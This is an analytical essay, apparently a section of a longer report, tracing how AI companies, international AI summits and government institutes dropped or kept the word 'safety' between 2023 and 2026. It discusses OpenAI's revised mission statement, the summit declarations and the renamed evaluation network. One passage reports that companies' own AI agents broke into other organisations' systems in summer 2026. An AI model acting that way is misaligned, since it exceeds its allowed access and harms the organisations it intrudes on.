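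OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return for 2024. Its returns for 2022 and 2023 described its aim as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 form, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Fortune (2026) reports that every earlier filing had included the word "safely".

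Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and linked it to OpenAI's move from a non-profit to a business more focused on profits. The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" supports his explanation. A company with shareholders can hardly make that claim, so OpenAI had to rewrite the sentence regardless of what the government called its institute. The removal of "safely" is harder to explain this way, since a profit-making company can also promise to be safe.

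The date of the change is uncertain. The form covers 2024, when both governments still had an AI Safety Institute, but OpenAI did not file it until November 2025, after both had dropped the name. OpenAI had already left out "safely" in March 2025, when it ended its submission with another version of the mission, "to ensure that as AI advances, it benefits everyone".

The tax form is good evidence that OpenAI stopped making one promise in an official document. It is weaker evidence that the company's attitude changed in 2024 or 2025, because OpenAI evidently described its mission differently to different readers. If it had used the shorter wording elsewhere for years, the new form may have made the tax return consistent with those other descriptions.

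### "Safety" in 2026

Some companies kept "safety" in the titles of their rules and plans. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Companies write such documents for customers, researchers and regulators in many countries as well as for the White House.

Anthropic was also using the word "safety" in public again by July 2025, when the administration finished its AI Action Plan. In its published response, Anthropic welcomed the plan's attention to "safety testing and security coordination", although it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules. Four months earlier, it had described much the same testing as a matter of national security.

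By autumn 2026 the companies were speaking more openly about losing control of AI, after their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, according to Reuters. In March 2025 it had wanted companies to work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Anthropic titled a post that August *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which treats the model's goals and protection against attack as parts of one job.

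Six companies, including Meta, then promised in the White House accord to monitor the alignment of their models. Goel reports in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw the accord as a way to reassure customers that AI systems would work as intended, and as a starting point for industry-wide safety standards. The word "safety" may be Goel's rather than Zuckerberg's.

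Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter that autumn. Mint's *Sam Altman turns ‘Ram Altman’ as backlash erupts* quotes him as saying that "people should always be in control of the future" and should not surrender it to superintelligence. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 had warned about governments using AI to control people, but not about humans losing control of AI.

The starkest company language may be in Anthropic's prospectus for its sale of shares, which listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Companies often list unlikely disasters in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if an investor sues, but few include the end of humanity.

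### Few companies switch to "Super Intelligence"

Trump's order to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" applied to federal agencies but not to companies. The leaders of several companies were at the White House the day he signed it.

Elon Musk adopted the new term most eagerly. Lidovky.cz's *Místo AI říkejte superinteligence, přikázal Trump. Opravovat se musel i Musk* reports that Musk, standing beside Trump, began telling reporters about the benefits of "AI", then stopped, apologised and said "SI", and that Trump thanked him and patted him on the shoulder. When someone on X asked whether SpaceXAI, the AI arm of his rocket company, would become SpaceXSI, Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that this would be the unit's third name change and that none of them changed the technology.

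Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also adopted the term "super intelligence". But The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* found no agreement among the companies to use it, even though six of them had just signed an accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title. Meta had already renamed its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, more than a year before the order.

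Altman reportedly declined to follow and would not rename OpenAI "OpenSI", because brands are hard to change. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026), he thought "superintelligence" described current systems more accurately but expected the public to keep saying "AI". He also doubted that the new word would make the technology less frightening. The report is second-hand and in Russian, so his exact English words may have been different.

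Altman's doubt seems reasonable, given what researchers mean by "superintelligence". David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, told the SF Standard that superintelligent AI would be very difficult or impossible to control. A company may call its chatbot superintelligent to impress customers, but anyone who knows the older meaning will take the word as a warning.

Musk, who wanted to please the president and already changed names often, promised to adopt Trump's new term. Altman agreed with the president about the word but kept the brand his customers knew.

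### Why the words changed

The companies may have written what they did in 2025 because they were adapting to their readers, responding to new risks, or less concerned about safety than before. More than one of these explanations could be true, even of the same company.

The case for adaptation is the easiest to make. The White House had asked how to preserve America's dominance in AI, so the responses addressed dominance. Altman's comments also suggest that OpenAI changed its tone for Trump. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that, in a Forbes interview in February 2026, Altman described Trump's job as making sure "America wins" and OpenAI's mission as serving everybody. Eleven months earlier, OpenAI had told Trump's officials that American-led AI should prevail over Chinese AI.

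Someone could sincerely hold both views, believing that all of humanity would be better off if America won. But OpenAI gave the White House only the view it would like. The subject of a document also matters. OpenAI's October 2025 letter to the same office was about energy and infrastructure, so readers shouldn't expect it to discuss alignment at length.

According to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, the risks had also changed by March 2025. Anthropic had just found its own model getting better at helping with biological weapons, so it had a good reason to write about them, and its security language matched its evidence fairly well.

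This explanation works less well for the other companies. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anybody had heard of the company. Meta, for example, was already defending open models on national security grounds in its March 2024 submission. New risks also can't explain why copyright became a security issue.

The incidents of summer 2026 could explain why companies talked more about control that year, since they were new and involved the companies' own agents. But the companies' audience was changing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused the shift in language. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. A company that wanted only to please the public would also have started using the word "safety" again.

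The most serious charge is that companies have become less committed to safety, and it is also the hardest to prove from vocabulary. OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its tax form could reflect lower commitment, but it could also be a lawyer's routine edit after a restructuring. Anthropic's submission is a good counterexample, because the company almost never wrote "safety" but asked for a stronger government tester and was willing to accept compulsory tests.

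The companies' requests are better evidence than their choice of words. Google argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", and it opposed broad duties to disclose how models work. These requests would have been the same if Google had mentioned safety throughout. If someone used a future Gemini model to create a pathogen, the user would be responsible under Google's proposal, and Google would have had to publish relatively little about the model beforehand. There are respectable arguments for this, because a developer often can't see what its customers are doing, but Google would have less at stake if its safeguards failed.

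Even that would show a decline in commitment only if Google had once accepted more responsibility. If it had been making the same request since 2023, its position had not changed, and it was now asking an administration more likely to agree.

A researcher could better separate the explanations by comparing what each company told officials in Washington, London and Brussels in the same month. If "safety" disappeared only from the American documents, the companies were probably adapting to their readers. If it disappeared from all of them just after tests revealed a new danger from criminals or spies, changing risks would be the more likely explanation.

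A researcher testing a company's commitment to safety would need evidence beyond its public statements. The most useful figures would be how many staff and how much computing power the company gives to safety research, and how long it allows for testing between finishing a model and releasing it. A company could also weaken its safety framework without removing "safety" from the title, so it would help to compare successive versions. They might show that, as its models became more capable, the company stopped testing for some danger or raised the level of risk at which it promised to act.

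## Summits and governments that kept or dropped the word

Governments have agreed on joint texts at four AI summits since 2023, and the wording shows how far the move away from "safety" spread beyond Britain and the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, 27 countries took part in the first summit and more than a hundred in the third.

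| Date | Summit | What kind of AI, or use of AI, it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Used "in a manner that is safe" |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "safe, innovative and inclusive" |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
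| June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" |

### From Bletchley to Paris

Only the first summit had "safety" in its name, and it was mostly about the dangers of AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the summit's aims as considering the risks of AI, especially from the most advanced models, and discussing how countries could reduce them together. A statement published by UK Parliament reported that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. The summit's declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", according to *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter in the discussion rated the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover.

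Six months later, the summit in Seoul covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) calls the three "inter-related goals". Most of the practical steps still concerned safety. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union promised to support the creation of AI safety institutes, and they took note of safety commitments by companies. Safety had therefore begun to lose its special place at the summits while Sunak and Biden, who had founded the two safety institutes, were still in office.

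The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) uses "safe" as one of seven adjectives for AI. It lists six priorities, including jobs, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries, and none is mainly about preventing harm from AI systems. It does say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and it praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. But the only risks it specifically promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", which is a social harm. A note says the text covers only civil uses of AI, which explains why it leaves out armies, but not why it leaves out terrorists or systems that escape human control.

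China and India signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The statement kept the word "safety" but did not mention loss of control. Three days later, Kyle dropped the word in a speech that also warned of loss of control.

### How "safe" became "secure" in New Delhi

India's organisers originally planned to keep the word. IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* lists "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of seven themes. It says that many countries, particularly poorer ones, lack tools to test the safety of models before release and detect bias automatically. On 9 February, Free Press Journal's *‘India AI Impact Summit 2026’ To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026) reported an official statement that still used that name for the working group on the subject.

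The next day, officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft of the summit's declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which changed the theme to "Secure and Trusted AI". The final declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has the same heading. Neither version contains the words "safe", "safety" or "bias".

The declaration does not use "security" quite as Kyle did, either. It recognises "the importance of security in AI systems", which sounds closer to the computing sense of the word, and it mentions no weapons, crimes or hostile states. One sentence seems to be a milder version of one from the 2023 Bletchley declaration. At Bletchley, governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's "potential risks", whereas in New Delhi they said it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "the potential security aspects".

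It is not public who asked for the change. The United States seems the most likely source, because it had refused to sign in Paris and signed this time. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought its signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's report still calls the working group "safe and trusted AI" after the summit. This gives some support to the idea that the United States asked for the change, because it suggests that India dropped "safe" only from the text that other governments had to sign.

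But the United States had other reasons to accept the declaration. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in New Delhi that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", as TIME reported, and the declaration imposes very little. It describes nearly every initiative as voluntary and praises "industry-led voluntary measures". Britain, which had also refused to sign in Paris, signed this time too. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including China, backed the text. A declaration that demanded as little but kept the word "safe" might have won as much support.

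The companies' promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, they made "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The "frontier AI commitments" released in New Delhi did not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on risk, according to TIME, and emphasised sharing data on how people use AI.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" but argued that safety still played a part in the discussions. It cited the declaration's call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". This is weak evidence, because the phrase mainly shows that the drafters had found a way to discuss safety without using the word.

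The G7 group of rich democracies moved in the same direction with a 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, which Lawfare described as a turn from the risks of AI to "an almost exclusive focus on its benefits". Lawfare attributed the change mainly to the Trump administration's influence, but also to geopolitical competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. That is plausible for 2025, but the Seoul summit had already added innovation to the agenda alongside safety eight months before Trump returned to office.

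### "Safe" returns for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The word "safe" is back in the second priority, but it describes how people use AI, and a model might be dangerous in ways that careful users cannot prevent.

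After summits named for "Safety", "Action" and "Impact", the next is officially called the Geneva AI Summit 2027, a title that doesn't commit the hosts to a theme. The Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and set aside nearly six million francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

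### The network of safety institutes

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to form a network of institutes that would share information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government. It began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which was the first chair.

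The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) uses "AI safety" throughout. It sets four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- shared approaches to interpreting the results
- helping countries at all levels of development to take part.

The four do not include monitoring incidents, which had been part of the plan in May. The network's aims had therefore narrowed slightly before it was renamed.

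The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change on 8 December, based on a draft document that used the term "re-focus". The UK government announced the change the next day.

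The official reasons were the network's "long-term priorities" and the "pace of AI development". Neither explains why the word "safety" was dropped, and rapid development is if anything a reason to pay more attention to safety. Narayan and Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, talked about trust and rigorous testing. The announcement does not mention risk, which the mission statement had mentioned repeatedly.

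A simpler explanation is that the old name had stopped being accurate. By December 2025 the British and American members were no longer called safety institutes. "Security" would have suited the British, but several other members still had "safety" in their names. All the members could accept "measurement", which is what NIST has always done.

The new name describes the network's later work fairly well. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance document for independent evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose suitable tests, make results comparable, keep proper logs and get a model to perform at its best. The last of these matters because a tester who gives up after one badly worded question may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

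The same methods would work equally well for testing whether a model is a good maths tutor. A network devoted to measurement can help its members look for any danger they choose, but it no longer tells them to look for dangers.

### Who kept "safety"

In July 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still had "safety" in their names. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Kyle quoted when he renamed his institute, also uses the word.

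The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses both words, in a chapter called "Safety and Security". Before the institutes were renamed, the Seoul Declaration had called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and welcomed a United Nations resolution with nearly the same phrase in its title. None of these texts treats security as a replacement for safety.

In February 2025, the same month that Britain dropped the word "safety", China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association's main function was to represent China abroad. Its Chinese name puts "development" first and uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so the association could have used "security" in its English name without changing the Chinese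 one. It presumably chose "safety" to match the names of the foreign institutes it wanted to meet.

French causes a similar difficulty. The French member of the network is called the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security in English, but *sécurité* covers much of what English speakers call safety (road safety is *sécurité routière*), so it would be a mistake to count France as siding with Kyle.

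### Does the name predict the work?

Singapore's institute kept "safety" in its name, while Britain's dropped it. From the names alone, a reader would expect Singapore's institute to study accidents in ordinary use and Britain's to study attackers.

In 2026 the Singapore institute wrote about how to test a finished AI product, not only the model inside it. It recommended realistic test environments and representative data, and it wanted evaluators to measure how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself. Representative data is more useful to the safety engineer Qi and colleagues describe than to their security engineer.

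This approach would suit the hiring program that ranks women too low. The fault may be in the employer's records or instructions, and testing only the underlying model could miss it. Singapore's advice starts with identifying the relevant risks, which can include bias, whereas British ministers have told their institute not to focus on bias.

The British half of the prediction fails, because the institute's control and alignment teams work on what the engineers' definitions make safety subjects.

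The name of Canada's institute fits its work no better. The institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible with the public about a test's purpose and methods, but should withhold sensitive material on weapons and cyber-attacks, and details of successful jailbreaks, because somebody might misuse them. The British institute was similarly selective in what it disclosed about its anthrax test.

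The French institute's advice could have come from any of the other institutes. For cases where time, money and access are short, it recommended first asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

These posts are a small sample of each institute's work, and the institutes were answering questions the network had raised in February rather than choosing their own subjects. The posts are still evidence against judging an institute's work by its name. Singapore's post fits the label "safety" reasonably well, but Canada's could easily have come from a security institute, and the British institute does some of the most ambitious safety research of any government body. Its large budget probably explains that more than its name does.
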